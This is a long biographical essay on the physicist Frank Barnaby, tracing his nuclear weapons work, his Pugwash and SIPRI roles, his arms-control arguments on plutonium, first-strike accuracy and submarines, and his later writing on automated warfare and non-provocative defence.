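# Frank Barnaby: nuclear weapons physicist, SIPRI director and writer on arms control

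## From weapons physicist to secretary of the Pugwash Conferences, 1927–1971

Frank Barnaby (27 September 1927 – 1 August 2020) was a British nuclear physicist who worked on his country's nuclear weapons in the 1950s and spent the rest of his life writing against the arms race. He served as executive secretary of the Pugwash Conferences, private meetings at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear dangers. From 1971 to 1981 he directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes data on the world's armaments. He then held professorships in Amsterdam and Minnesota, and later spent many years as a consultant to the Oxford Research Group, a British organisation that worked on peace and security. Campaigners and lawyers came to him because he had worked in a weapons laboratory and could explain nuclear weapons in plain English.

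### Plutonium and deterrence

Much of what Barnaby argued depends on the fact that power stations and bombs can use the same material. In fission, a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain kinds of heavy atom and splits it, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A reactor keeps this reaction steady and uses the heat to make steam, while in a bomb the reaction grows so fast that it releases its energy in about a millionth of a second. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons instead. Within days of absorbing one, it turns into plutonium-239, which also splits readily.

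A reactor running on uranium makes plutonium whether or not its owner wants it. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, among intensely radioactive waste, until a chemical plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium out. This step, called reprocessing, worries people concerned about nuclear weapons because separated plutonium can go into fresh fuel or into a weapon. A state can also use enriched uranium instead of plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to two or three per cent for a typical power reactor of the 1960s or to about 94 per cent for a weapon.

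Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive a first strike, an attack meant to destroy them before their owner can use them. Arms control leaves the weapons in existence but limits their number, type, testing or spread to make war less likely, whereas disarmament gets rid of them.

### Aldermaston and Maralinga

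Accounts differ on whether Barnaby was born in Andover, Hampshire, or in Farnborough. He attended Andover Grammar School and was conscripted into the Royal Air Force in 1946. He earned his degrees, including a doctorate in nuclear physics, at the University of London.

In 1951 he joined the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment at Aldermaston in Berkshire, where Britain designed its nuclear weapons. Britain had been working on a bomb since 1947 but had not yet exploded one. Its first test was in October 1952, when a 25-kiloton device (equal to 25,000 tons of TNT) exploded in the hull of the frigate HMS *Plym* at the Monte Bello Islands, according to National Indigenous Times' *Montebello nuclear test 70 years on*. Britain carried out twelve nuclear tests in Australia, all during Barnaby's six years at Aldermaston.

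A weapons laboratory needs radiation physicists because most of the information about whether a design worked comes from measuring radiation. These measurements show how much of the bomb's core split and where the radioactive debris went. One kilogram of plutonium releases about 17 kilotons if every atom splits. A test team can collect debris, compare the amount of fission products with the amount of unsplit metal, and work out the device's efficiency. Other instruments track the fallout on the ground and in the air.

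Barnaby monitored tests at Maralinga, in the South Australian desert, in 1956 and 1957, although it is less clear which of these measurements he was responsible for. Aldermaston looked for uninhabited or sparsely populated land for security and public health reasons, according to the National Archives of Australia, and Maralinga became the permanent range after a formal British request in 1954. AIATSIS, the Australian institute for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander studies, lists seven explosions there. Operation Buffalo consisted of four, on 27 September and 4, 11 and 22 October 1956. Operation Antler consisted of the other three, on 14 and 25 September and 9 October 1957.

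Antler tested new, lighter weapons. The history of the range on doc.surf gives the three yields as 0.93, 5.67 and 26.6 kilotons. By the rule of thumb above, the smallest explosion came from splitting about 50 grams of metal and the largest from about a kilogram and a half. In the smallest test, the scientists also used cobalt pellets as a tracer to help measure the yield, which started a rumour that Britain was building a "cobalt bomb", a weapon meant to produce long-lasting fallout.

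Barnaby later described a nuclear explosion as both beautiful and disturbing. Bryan Hackett, an RAF clerk who was also on the range at Buffalo, recalls in the British Library interview *Bryan Hackett* that he could see the bones in his own hands. In an account published by AIATSIS, a witness from the country around the test sites remembers minding small children in camp when a shadow passed over and the air turned hazy. A royal commission reported in 1985 that significant radiation hazards remained at many of the Maralinga sites, and the clean-up it recommended ended only in 2000.

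Barnaby left Aldermaston in 1957 for University College London. In its memorial notice, SIPRI says only that he "moved on", and the reference entry *Barnaby, Charles Frank* lists the change of job without giving a motive. He may have been influenced by what he had seen in the desert, or by the first Pugwash meeting in July of that year. He then stayed in radiation science for at least ten years before arms control became his work, which fits a slow change of mind as well as a sudden one.

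### University College London and the Pugwash office

In London he lectured at University College and was on the senior scientific staff of the Medical Research Council, the public body that funds British medical research. *Radionuclides in Medicine* (1970), one of his books from the end of this period, shows that his expertise had shifted to medicine. Radionuclides are radioactive forms of the elements, and doctors use them to trace processes in the body and to treat disease.

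Exactly when Barnaby left for Pugwash is uncertain. SIPRI and the Oxford Research Group biography reproduced in SourceWatch's *Frank Barnaby* both date the end of his London post to 1967 and place the Pugwash job loosely in the late 1960s. The reference entry has him in the London post until 1969 and at Pugwash from 1969 to 1971. The file that begins with a memorandum by Bernard Feld, the physicist who chaired the American Pugwash committee (Feld 1969, *Proposals for Sochi agenda*), includes a participant list for October 1969 that gives "Dr. C. F. Barnaby" as executive secretary. A memorandum of 28 May 1969 announces the publication of the first Pugwash monograph, *Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, edited by Barnaby. He must have been working for Pugwash well before that May, though he could have edited the book without holding an office. The reference entry dates the book to 1971,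 perhaps from a later edition, so its other dates should be treated with some caution. It seems more likely than not that he started at Pugwash before 1969.

Pugwash grew out of a manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it as his last public act. According to British Pugwash (2025), the physicist Joseph Rotblat chaired the press conference, and the first meeting followed in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had a lodge and paid for the meeting. The aim was to bring Soviet and Western scientists together. Rotblat (2001) recalled that relations between them had hardly existed under Stalin.

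The meetings depended on privacy. When Feld polled his committee in July 1969 on which science writers to invite, he noted that they would have to follow the usual rules, which kept working groups entirely off the record and barred anyone from attributing a position to a person or a national group. Soviet academicians and American advisers could thus explore ideas that their governments had not approved. Sometimes the meetings went beyond discussion. In June 1967, a meeting in Paris between Rotblat and three French, three American and two Soviet scientists opened a secret channel to the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh, though the war continued. According to Pugwash History (2009), the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, persuaded President Johnson to let him take personal charge of the channel.

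Pugwash's central office was tiny for such an ambitious enterprise. Rotblat, the first secretary-general, also had a university career, and letters in BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's archive, show that Russell sent him cheques for £100 and £400 to help pay for a secretary. Pugwash (1963) told members in its newsletter that the proceedings of that year's conference would have to wait until the office had the staff to prepare them. Rotblat was still editing the newsletter himself in April 1967.

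An executive secretary could fill this gap. No formal description of Barnaby's duties has come to light, but Pugwash had many meetings to organise. *Participants in the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs meetings, 1957–2007* (Butcher, Milne and Vaughn, 2007) lists eleven for 1969 and 1970 alone, in places from Mariánské Lázně to Stanford. Each needed a host, an agenda, invitations, visas and papers sent out in advance. Rotblat did much of this work himself. In the summer of 1969, for example, Feld was telling Americans to send Rotblat both their papers and their arrival times. Barnaby's contribution is clearest in the publications. Pugwash held its first two specialised symposia in 1968, one in London on the control of peaceful atomic energy and one in Denmark on missile defence. Barnaby edited a book on each subject, the second with the Danish researcher Anders Boserup.

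### Missile defence at Sochi

The October 1969 conference at Sochi, on the Soviet Black Sea coast, best shows what occupied Pugwash while Barnaby was its executive secretary. It drew 101 scientists from 29 countries. Robert Neild, whom Barnaby would succeed at SIPRI two years later, attended as an observer.

Two new weapons dominated the nuclear discussion. Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) were meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. The working group on nuclear weapons concluded that either would set off a new round of the arms race, even if neither side wanted one, because military planners rate the enemy's forces at the top of the plausible range and their own at the bottom.

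Suppose, for example, that one side believes it needs 100 warheads to get through to deter the other, whose new defences might stop anything between 10 and 80 per cent of them. It plans for the worst case, 80 per cent, and builds 500. The other side plans for its own worst case, in which its defences stop only 10 per cent, so it prepares for 450 warheads to get through, where the first side counted on 100. It then builds more weapons, and both stockpiles have grown even though neither government has lied or planned an attack.

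The group wanted an early moratorium on MIRV tests and ABM deployment, partly because a country can usually observe a rival's flight tests from outside but cannot easily inspect its research. It also held that a drastically smaller stockpile would be enough to deter. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 but let MIRVs go ahead. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Pugwash Conferences* says Pugwash made vital contributions to that treaty, among others. The Academy sponsored the American group, so it is hardly a neutral judge, and both governments had strong reasons of their own to avoid the expense. Still, the scientists had worked out the argument before official talks opened in November 1969.

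Sochi also exposed the limits of private diplomacy. Soviet-led forces had invaded Czechoslovakia fourteen months earlier, and the draft agenda had an item on Czechoslovakia and European security. The working group dropped it, unanimously, at the request of the Czechoslovak committee. (The subject came up under other headings anyway, with what the closing statement called "very conflicting views".)

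Years later, in *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30*, Barnaby (1987) wrote that most international institutions do their job well for ten to fifteen years and then linger. He thought Pugwash had begun to fade with its goal of complete nuclear disarmament "totally unfulfilled". By his reckoning, the good years ended between 1967 and 1972, when he worked there. He blamed elitism, noting that only about 1,000 of the world's 2.5 million research scientists had ever attended and that the young stayed away. Martin Kaplan, then secretary-general, replied in *Pugwash Is Alive and Well, Thank You* that the pace had quickened in recent years, with four to six smaller meetings a year on top of the annual conference, but he called Barnaby's account of the early achievements fair. More meetings don't really answer the complaint about young scientists, and the organisers had been worrying about that since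 Sochi, where their closing statement described the involvement of a younger generation as vital.

### *The Nuclear Future*

In June 1969, Barnaby made his own case in *The Nuclear Future* (Barnaby, Williams and Williams, 1969), a pamphlet for the Fabian Society, a British socialist society close to the Labour Party. Reference works often list him as its sole author, but it has three. Barnaby's name appears over the first chapter, and the next two, on nuclear energy and its inspection, continue his argument without naming another author.

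He began by arguing that diplomacy had moved more slowly than military technology. In thirty years the world had gone through three military revolutions: nuclear energy, intercontinental missiles, and electronic communications and control. Over the same period diplomats had produced four arms control treaties, three of which he rated as minor successes. The fourth, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and commit their owners to disarmament talks, but it was not yet in force. He thought arms control would simplify the problem of keeping peace among sovereign states but not solve it. He rejected the view that heavily armed states leave each other alone, because it wrongly assumes that every leader will use power responsibly.

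The pamphlet centres on a calculation of how many bombs could be made with plutonium from power reactors. A reactor produces between 0.2 and 0.5 kilograms of plutonium a year for each megawatt of electricity it supplies, so a 1,000-megawatt station makes at least 200 kilograms annually. A bomb needs about 5 kilograms. The world's reactors were then producing some 5,000 kilograms a year, enough in principle for 1,000 bombs, and Barnaby expected more than 100,000 kilograms a year by 1980, enough for 20,000. He assumed that plutonium from power stations could be used in weapons, which he later had to defend.

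Although he is known as a critic of the plutonium industry, Barnaby concluded that the benefits of nuclear power were so great that its development "should not, and could not, be impeded". He wrote warmly of giant reactor complexes that would make fertiliser and desalinate water for countries like India. He proposed inspection as a safeguard against the danger, but recognised the limits of the existing inspectors. The arms control agency of the Western European Union, a defence pact of seven states, had to ask permission before visiting a site and give at least a week's notice, and it could not recruit experts in nuclear weapons.

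He also tried to predict which states would build the bomb. He wrote that India, Italy, Japan and West Germany could already separate plutonium on their own soil or would soon be able to, and that each could field a small nuclear force in about five years. Israel's research reactor, which France had supplied without safeguards, already made enough plutonium for roughly one weapon a year. He would discuss that reactor again as an expert witness in the 1980s. He argued that states wanted the bomb for status or security, and that the treaty would restrain those that wanted status because breaking a promise would damage their prestige. India, which feared China, was the exception and would probably not sign.

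He was right about India, which has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and in 1974 exploded a device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. The pamphlet had singled out that reactor for its lack of safeguards. Italy, Japan and West Germany did not build nuclear weapons, although he had feared that an Indian bomb might lead Japan to do so. He was also right about the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. He warned that centrifuge plants would use far less power than older enrichment plants and would be easier to hide, and Pakistan later used centrifuges to enrich uranium for its bomb.

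Barnaby's forecasts for the nuclear industry were too high. He expected over 300,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980, but the world had less than half of that. He also expected breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they burn, to enter wide commercial use in the 1980s, and they never did. He was passing on projections that most experts shared at the time. The plutonium supply on which his warning rested therefore grew more slowly than he had predicted, but his political argument about which governments would want a bomb, and why, held up much better.

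## Directing the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 1971–1981

In 1971 Barnaby moved to Stockholm to succeed Robert Neild as director of SIPRI. Unlike Pugwash, SIPRI worked in public. Its researchers used only published or freely available information, and anyone could read their results.

### Why Sweden founded SIPRI

Sweden set up the institute in 1966 to mark 150 years of unbroken peace. The idea came from Alva Myrdal, the Swedish ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva, who chaired its planning commission. *Snakes and ladders* (Perlo-Freeman and Sköns, 2016), a history of SIPRI's spending data, reports that she first meant it to study nuclear weapons. By the time the institute opened, its remit also included chemical and biological weapons, arms transfers and military spending. East and West had little trust in each other, and she hoped to give negotiators impartial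 figures they could rely on.

The Swedish Parliament funded SIPRI, and an international board governed it. SIPRI's 1977 Yearbook lists board members from Sweden, Britain, Norway, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia and the Netherlands, and the 1981 Yearbook adds an East German. Neild, Barnaby's predecessor as director, was vice-chairman in both years. Myrdal's husband, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, had chaired the board until 1973. SIPRI also had an advisory Scientific Council of 24 members. UEA's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)*, an archive catalogue, quotes a 1966 letter in which the British disarmament minister, Lord Chalfont, urged the government scientist Solly Zuckerman to join the council and give it a "firm basis of realpolitik".

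Barnaby took over a working institute from Neild, an economist. SIPRI's obituary of Neild credits him with starting the institute's research on the arms trade and on chemical and biological warfare. He also founded the Yearbook, which first appeared in 1969 and was meant to provide "a factual and balanced account of a controversial subject".

### How a spending figure reached the Yearbook

SIPRI's military spending figures show how the open-source method worked. SIPRI counted the money spent on armed forces and did not try to measure the strength it bought. It therefore included military aid in the donor's total, not the recipient's. For the early Yearbooks, researchers took most of their raw figures from the United Nations, NATO, the American aid agency and the *Statesman's Yearbook*, a commercial reference work. They generally avoided other people's compilations because these were not always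 based on open sources.

Elisabeth Sköns arrived as a student in late 1978 to compile the tables. She inherited the Yearbooks, a small box of cards naming the sources for some countries, instructions, blank worksheets and a calculator. She started two worksheets for each country. She used the first to record the figures from every source she could find and the series SIPRI would publish, and the second to convert that series to calendar years, constant-price dollars and a share of national output. By 1979 she had rebuilt the data back to 1950.

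Suppose a country's financial year ends in June, and it budgets 100 million pesos for one year and 140 million for the next. The calendar year covers half of each, so its figure is 120 million. If prices have risen 20 per cent since the base year, that equals 100 million base-year pesos, or $10 million in the table at ten pesos to the dollar. When one source stopped and another replaced it, the two often had to be reconciled. If the newer source was consistently more than about 3 per cent higher in the years both covered, SIPRI raised the older figures by a fixed percentage to remove the gap. This assumes that spending the older source left out, such as pensions, had grown at the same rate as the rest.

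The method missed spending that governments hid, such as weapons bought outside the official budget. If several sources agreed exactly, they had probably all copied the same government figure. Perlo-Freeman and Sköns point out that SIPRI warned from the start that its figures were often unsuitable for comparing countries and better for showing how fast spending was rising. The communist economies were the hardest to measure because they had no market prices or exchange rates to convert with. In 1987 SIPRI stopped publishing world totals, partly because it lacked reliable Soviet and Chinese data.

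Barnaby was less cautious when he wrote for effect. In his introduction to SIPRI's 1979 Yearbook, he put world military spending at about $410 billion a year, or "nearly $1 million per minute". That total works out to about $780,000 per minute. His statement that spending had risen by about half in real terms over twenty years was better supported, although it also depended on estimates for the Soviet bloc.

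SIPRI's figures for nuclear stockpiles were even less reliable. In a 1976 book for its tenth anniversary, the institute estimated the world's nuclear weapons at about 15 tons of TNT per person. In his introduction three years later, Barnaby gave a figure of about 3 tonnes. The world's nuclear explosive power had not fallen by four-fifths in that time. Governments kept the number and power of their warheads secret, so SIPRI had to guess at both.

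### Yearbooks, booklets and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Barnaby supervised the Yearbook and wrote parts of it. In the 1977 volume he wrote the opening sections on the year's weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, and the aircraft and missiles that could carry them. He wrote the introduction to the 1979 volume, and SIPRI credits him with the introduction and an appendix in the 1980 volume. Specialists wrote most of the rest. They included Jozef Goldblat on treaties, Bhupendra Jasani on military satellites and Randall Forsberg, who later started the American campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze.

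His most personal statement from these years is the preface he signed in 1977. The preface to SIPRI's 1974 Yearbook had complained about the lack of progress in disarmament but credited the American–Soviet arms talks with important political results. By 1977 Barnaby had lost patience, writing that fifteen years of negotiation had "totally disillusioned" those who expected step-by-step agreements to end the arms race. The only weapons that governments had agreed to destroy were biological ones, which had little military value. Even so, he wrote that SIPRI believed ordinary diplomacy could still produce a far-reaching disarmament treaty that included nuclear weapons.

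The preface explains at length why such a treaty was urgent but barely explains why it was feasible. In 1979 Barnaby described obstacles that made it look less feasible. He wrote of a "military-industrial-bureaucratic-academic complex" whose interest in high spending was almost politically irresistible. He also calculated that SALT II, the arms agreement then under negotiation, would limit each side to 2,250 missile launchers and bombers while the American arsenal grew from about 10,000 strategic warheads to about 14,000. As a next step, he preferred a ban on all nuclear tests, which would make new warheads harder to develop.

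Diplomats later achieved more than most people expected in 1977. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and deep cuts in long-range weapons followed. But both countries kept large arsenals, and no nuclear-armed state has signed the kind of treaty Barnaby had in mind.

Much of SIPRI's other work under him concerned the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members meet every five years to review it. SIPRI recalls that he convened many expert discussions on the first two review conferences, in 1975 and 1980. For the 1975 conference he also wrote an illustrated booklet, *Preventing Nuclear-weapon Proliferation* (1975), meant to help ordinary citizens judge the issue for themselves. Another booklet, *Nuclear Disarmament or Nuclear War?* (1975), set out the case for disarmament, and SIPRI based a third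 mainly on the 1975 Yearbook. In December 1976 the Press reported in *M.P.s lobbied on arms race* (1976) that a peace foundation had sent his paper on the arms race to every member of New Zealand's parliament.

Before the 1980 conference SIPRI held two meetings in Stockholm. At the first, in October 1978, participants looked for technical ways to keep civilian nuclear material out of bombs. SIPRI published the papers in *Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* (1979), including "Can plutonium be made weapon-proof?" by Bernard Feld of Pugwash. A year later the institute had concluded that there was no technical solution, because too many countries already had the skills. At the second meeting, from 31 October to 2 November 1979, experts therefore discussed a political approach, which was to put enrichment and reprocessing, the steps that can yield bomb material, under international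 control. A government that wanted to divert material from a shared plant would have to do it in front of its partners. The experts also discussed common storage for plutonium and an international fuel bank, which would give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants.

SIPRI's *Internationalization to Prevent the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1980) acknowledged that the details were unresolved, and they largely still are. The 1980 conference ended without an agreed declaration. Of the ideas from Stockholm, the fuel bank has come closest to being carried out. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened a reserve of reactor-grade uranium in Kazakhstan in 2017 and received the first delivery two years later.

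Barnaby's view of the Non-Proliferation Treaty shifted. In 1977 he wrote that it had failed and that the most anyone could hope for was to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1980 he co-authored the SIPRI book *The NPT: The Main Political Barrier to Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*. The later judgement looks better now, since far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than had the technical means to do so.

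The other main books of his directorship were *The Nuclear Age* (1974), *Tactical Nuclear Weapons: European Perspectives* (1978) and *Prospects for Peace* (1980), which he published outside SIPRI. Library lists can exaggerate his share of the institute's output. For example, SIPRI's catalogue lists only Barnaby as author or editor of the 1979 book on nuclear energy, but Jasani and Goldblat wrote its introductions and Joseph Rotblat wrote its closing chapter.

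### The first-strike warning

Barnaby thought the arsenals were already so large that more warheads would make no military difference. He worried instead about accuracy. A warhead can miss its target by a kilometre and still wreck a city, but it must explode very close to a silo, a hardened underground launcher, to destroy the missile inside. Scientific American (1983) estimated that a half-megaton warhead, the size carried by the most accurate Soviet multiple-warhead missiles, had to explode within about 300 metres of an American Minuteman silo to do this.

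Engineers express accuracy as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the shots land. It is in effect the median miss distance. *Notes on Firing Theory*, a text from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the standard formula for a target that dies if the warhead lands inside the lethal radius and survives otherwise:

Chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

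When the lethal radius and the CEP are equal, the chance of destroying the target is 50 per cent. Halving the CEP raises the ratio of lethal radius to CEP to 2 and its square to 4, so the chance rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. Getting the same result with a bigger explosion would take a warhead roughly eight times as powerful, because the lethal radius grows with the cube root of the power.

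The 1979 Yearbook gave a circular error probable (CEP) of 450 metres for the Soviet SS-19, which carried six half-megaton warheads. With a lethal radius of 300 metres, each warhead would have had about a 27 per cent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo. At half that CEP, the chance would have been about 71 per cent.

Barnaby's own example was the American Minuteman III. New guidance was cutting its CEP from 350 metres to 200, and a warhead more than twice as powerful was on its way. He wrote that the improved missile would destroy a Soviet silo nearly 60 per cent of the time with one shot and about 95 per cent of the time with two. These figures are inconsistent, because two independent shots at 60 per cent would succeed 84 per cent of the time, and reaching 95 per cent would require a chance of about 78 per cent for each shot. Barnaby was right that the missile was becoming more effective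 against silos, but he either overstated the two-shot figure or understated the single-shot one.

Official American policy had been to deter attack by threatening Soviet cities. Missiles accurate enough to hit silos, which crews could now re-aim quickly, suited a counterforce strategy, which means fighting a nuclear war by attacking the enemy's weapons. Barnaby believed that the weapons came first and that governments then adapted their policies to justify them. He argued that deterrence could not require anything new because the enemy's psychology had not changed.

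The American defence secretary, Harold Brown, had a different explanation, which Barnaby quoted. Brown held that a strategy based only on destroying cities "no longer is wholly credible", because it could deter only a narrow range of attacks. A president might well hesitate to destroy Moscow, and lose New York in return, over a strike on a few remote bases. Barnaby also conceded that probably more than half of all warheads had been aimed at military targets for many years. That weakens his claim about cause and effect, since planners had wanted to hit such targets long before their missiles were accurate, but it doesn't weaken his point about danger.

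The last step was the temptation to strike first. Barnaby thought an attacker only had to believe it could destroy enough enemy weapons to reduce the retaliation to a level its leaders found "acceptable" for some political goal, and reckless leaders would accept more. In the 1977 preface he described how a local war between states armed by the great powers could turn nuclear and draw in those powers, one of which might then see a chance to win by firing first.

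However, a large part of each arsenal was at sea. Barnaby wrote in his introduction that the United States had 31 Poseidon submarines, each with 16 missiles and about 160 warheads, and that a single submarine could obliterate every Soviet city of more than 150,000 people. Even if a Soviet attack had destroyed every silo, every bomber and 30 of the 31 submarines, the retaliation would still have been more than any sane government would accept.

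He knew this, so his argument depended on submarines becoming easy to find. SIPRI had made the strongest case for this in its 1976 anniversary book, which described how hunter-killer submarines could continuously trail missile submarines, probably with more than one following each. It concluded that the capability to attack the other side's submarine force successfully was "certain". Andrew Wilson wrote in *Improved weapons raise risk of war* that many naval experts would question that word, but that defence planners no longer took the safety of submarines for granted.

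By 1979 Barnaby was more cautious about current capabilities. Drawing on a chapter by the SIPRI researcher Owen Wilkes, he wrote that American forces could already seriously limit, but not prevent, retaliation by Soviet submarines. The submarines had to reach the open ocean through narrow channels and spent much of their time in or near port. He was bolder about the future, writing that the effort going into submarine detection would "almost certainly" succeed in time, through steady improvement and without any breakthrough.

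He was partly right about the Soviet boats. In 1978 the American submarine *Batfish* followed one for more than six weeks. But the general forecast has not come true in nearly half a century. Missile submarines are still the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal for an enemy to destroy. Light and radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so navies hunt mainly by sound, and builders have made submarines much quieter.

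Barnaby also defended his warning by arguing that perception mattered more than fact. In 1977 he granted that a leader who believed in a successful first strike would probably be wrong, but added that this was "hardly a consolation", since civilisation would be destroyed in the process. The argument is fair, and miscalculation has started many wars. But it also makes his warning almost impossible to disprove, because no evidence about submarines can rule out the possibility that a leader will miscalculate.

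### Bean counting and peace research

People who met Barnaby at SIPRI tended to remember him warmly. Dan Smith, a later director, found him "unfailingly encouraging" to a young researcher. The Danish peace researcher Jan Oberg, who spent weeks there as a student in the 1970s, recalled offices in a Stockholm skyscraper, with the leadership on the top floor and the staff who clipped newspapers lower down. He remembered Barnaby's dynamic leadership, passion for abolishing nuclear weapons and "dark rusty voice", and doubted that the SIPRI of 2016 would invite such a character.

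Oberg also criticized the modern SIPRI. He admired its meticulous "bean counting" from open sources but said that it was not peace research, because a list of weapons does not explain how people settle conflicts or what makes peace last. In transnational.live's *50 years in peace and conflict research* (2025), he looked back on Barnaby's time as "the days when SIPRI did peace research".

The contents of the Yearbooks make that contrast hard to sustain. The first sixteen chapters of the 1979 volume cover spending, weapons, satellites, treaties and the laws of war, and none is about mediation or reconciliation. SIPRI under Barnaby also compiled figures on arms, and it had good reason to. Myrdal's commission had spoken of understanding the conditions for a stable peace, but it had also recommended that the institute concentrate on armaments and their control. Oberg may have felt that the later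 institute lacked a director who said openly what he thought the figures were for. Barnaby's readiness to do so was hard to reconcile with Neild's promise of a balanced account, and in the case of the submarines it led SIPRI to claim more than its evidence could support.

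## Professorships and The Automated Battlefield, 1981–1988

After ten years at SIPRI, Barnaby was a guest professor at the Free University of Amsterdam from 1981 to 1985. In 1985 he held the Harold Stassen Chair of International Relations at the University of Minnesota. Stassen, a former governor of the state, had advised President Eisenhower on disarmament. In these years Barnaby wrote mainly about how computers were changing weapons and how Western Europe could defend itself without nuclear weapons. He came to believe that the new weapons could make such a defence possible.

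Defence was an urgent question in the Netherlands. In December 1979 NATO had decided to base 572 new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, 48 of them on Dutch soil, and in November 1981 some 400,000 people marched through Amsterdam in protest. Opponents of the missiles had to explain what else would stop a Soviet invasion.

### From microchips to robot war

Barnaby wrote the chapter "Microelectronics in war" for *Microelectronics and Society*, a report to the Club of Rome edited by Friedrichs and Schaff (1982). The Club, an international group best known for *The Limits to Growth*, wanted to know how microchips would affect jobs, factories and poor countries. War was also relevant because armed forces had been the first big buyers of chips. In the early 1960s, American military and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits produced, many of them for missile guidance.

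A small, cheap computer inside a missile can compare the missile's position with its intended path many times a second and correct the course until impact. Accuracy then depends much less on the distance to the target or the skill of the gunner. Barnaby returned to the subject in "Microelectronics and war", a chapter in *The Militarization of High Technology*, edited by Tirman (1984). He also edited *Future War* (1984), about how armies might fight in the following decade. *The Automated Battlefield* came out in October 1986, a few weeks after he had questioned the Israeli nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu for a London newspaper.

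The idea of an automated battlefield predated the book. From the late 1960s American aircraft dropped microphones and vibration detectors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route from North to South Vietnam, and computers in Thailand used the signals to direct bombers. Science for the People's *Toys Against the People (Or Remote Warfare)* (1973), an article by anti-war activists, called this a "primitive automated battlefield" and outlined a successor at least 100 times more efficient. The activists probably overrated the original system, since the air force reported destroying so many trucks that the CIA did not believe the count.

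In *The Automated Battlefield*, Barnaby (1986) described a war in which drones advance instead of soldiers, while commanders follow them on video screens. According to the description of the 1987 paperback at the bookseller Menrva Books (1987), armies were interested in robots partly because weapons had become so lethal that people were less able, physically or psychologically, to face the battlefield.

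### How the system would work

The system starts with detection. A reconnaissance satellite in low orbit passes over a stretch of road for only a few minutes at a time, so it can find a tank division's base but cannot follow a column on the move. Unmanned aircraft can circle for hours, and buried sensors pick up the vibration of passing vehicles. In June 1982 Israel flew drones over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley to watch Syrian anti-aircraft batteries and to trick the crews into switching on their radars. It then destroyed most of the batteries in an afternoon.

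A computer then has to identify what the sensors have detected by comparing its heat, shape or vibration with stored patterns for a tank or a truck. This was the weakest step in the mid-1980s. In May 1985 an experimental Pentagon vehicle that followed a road using a camera and a computer covered about a kilometre at three kilometres an hour. Its task was easier than identifying targets in battle, because it only had to find the edges of the road and nobody was trying to deceive it.

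The command system then combines the reports, ranks the targets and assigns a weapon to each. Tanks driving at 20 kilometres an hour travel more than three kilometres in ten minutes, so if officers take that long to pass reports up and orders down, the missile may arrive at an empty field. Armies automate this step to save time, and the fastest system is one in which nobody has to approve the shot.

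The last part is the missile. An ordinary laser-guided weapon needs someone to keep a beam on the target until impact. The increasingly "intelligent" missiles that interested Barnaby would carry their own sensors and home on heat or radar reflections without further help. The American Assault Breaker programme tried to combine several of these parts. In a test in New Mexico at the end of 1982, small homing weapons released from a single missile hit several tanks, though the tanks were standing still.

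According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Automated Battlefield* (1986), Barnaby believed that warfare could become completely automated within 20 or 30 years, with machines and computerised missiles fighting without direct human intervention. Most of the parts needed for this already existed in some form when he wrote the book.

He counted "Star Wars" among the relevant technologies and wrote a separate guide to it, *What on Earth Is Star Wars?* (1986). "Star Wars" was President Reagan's 1983 plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. The best time to hit a large Soviet missile was during the five minutes or so when its engines were burning, before it released its warheads. That left a president almost no time to decide, so computers would have had to open fire more or less on their own. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the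 project because he thought nobody could trust a program of that size without testing it in a real nuclear attack. The United States ended the project in 1993 without deploying any weapons in space.

### Defence without offence

Barnaby and Egbert Boeker, a physicist at the Free University, set out what Barnaby saw as a better use for the new technology in *Defence without Offence* (1982). The London publisher Housmans issued the 60-page pamphlet with the Bradford School of Peace Studies, and a longer Dutch version appeared the same year.

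Barnaby and Boeker began *Non-Nuclear, Non-Provocative Defence for Europe* (1988) with the widely held view that the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact would probably defeat NATO in a few weeks unless NATO used battlefield nuclear weapons. They quoted General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who told the Dutch parliament in January 1983 that he would have to turn to nuclear weapons "fairly quickly" after a conventional attack. "We have built ourselves a short war," he said. NATO lacked the troops, ammunition and reserve stocks to keep fighting.

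Many of those weapons would have exploded in West Germany, where villages were close together. Barnaby and Boeker concluded that NATO would do so much damage to its own side that the threat to use them was "incredible". If Soviet leaders didn't believe the threat, it couldn't deter them. Defenders of NATO's policy had a reasonable reply: Soviet leaders only had to be unsure, because even a small chance of nuclear war is a strong reason not to invade. Even so, NATO was relying on a threat it might be mad to carry out.

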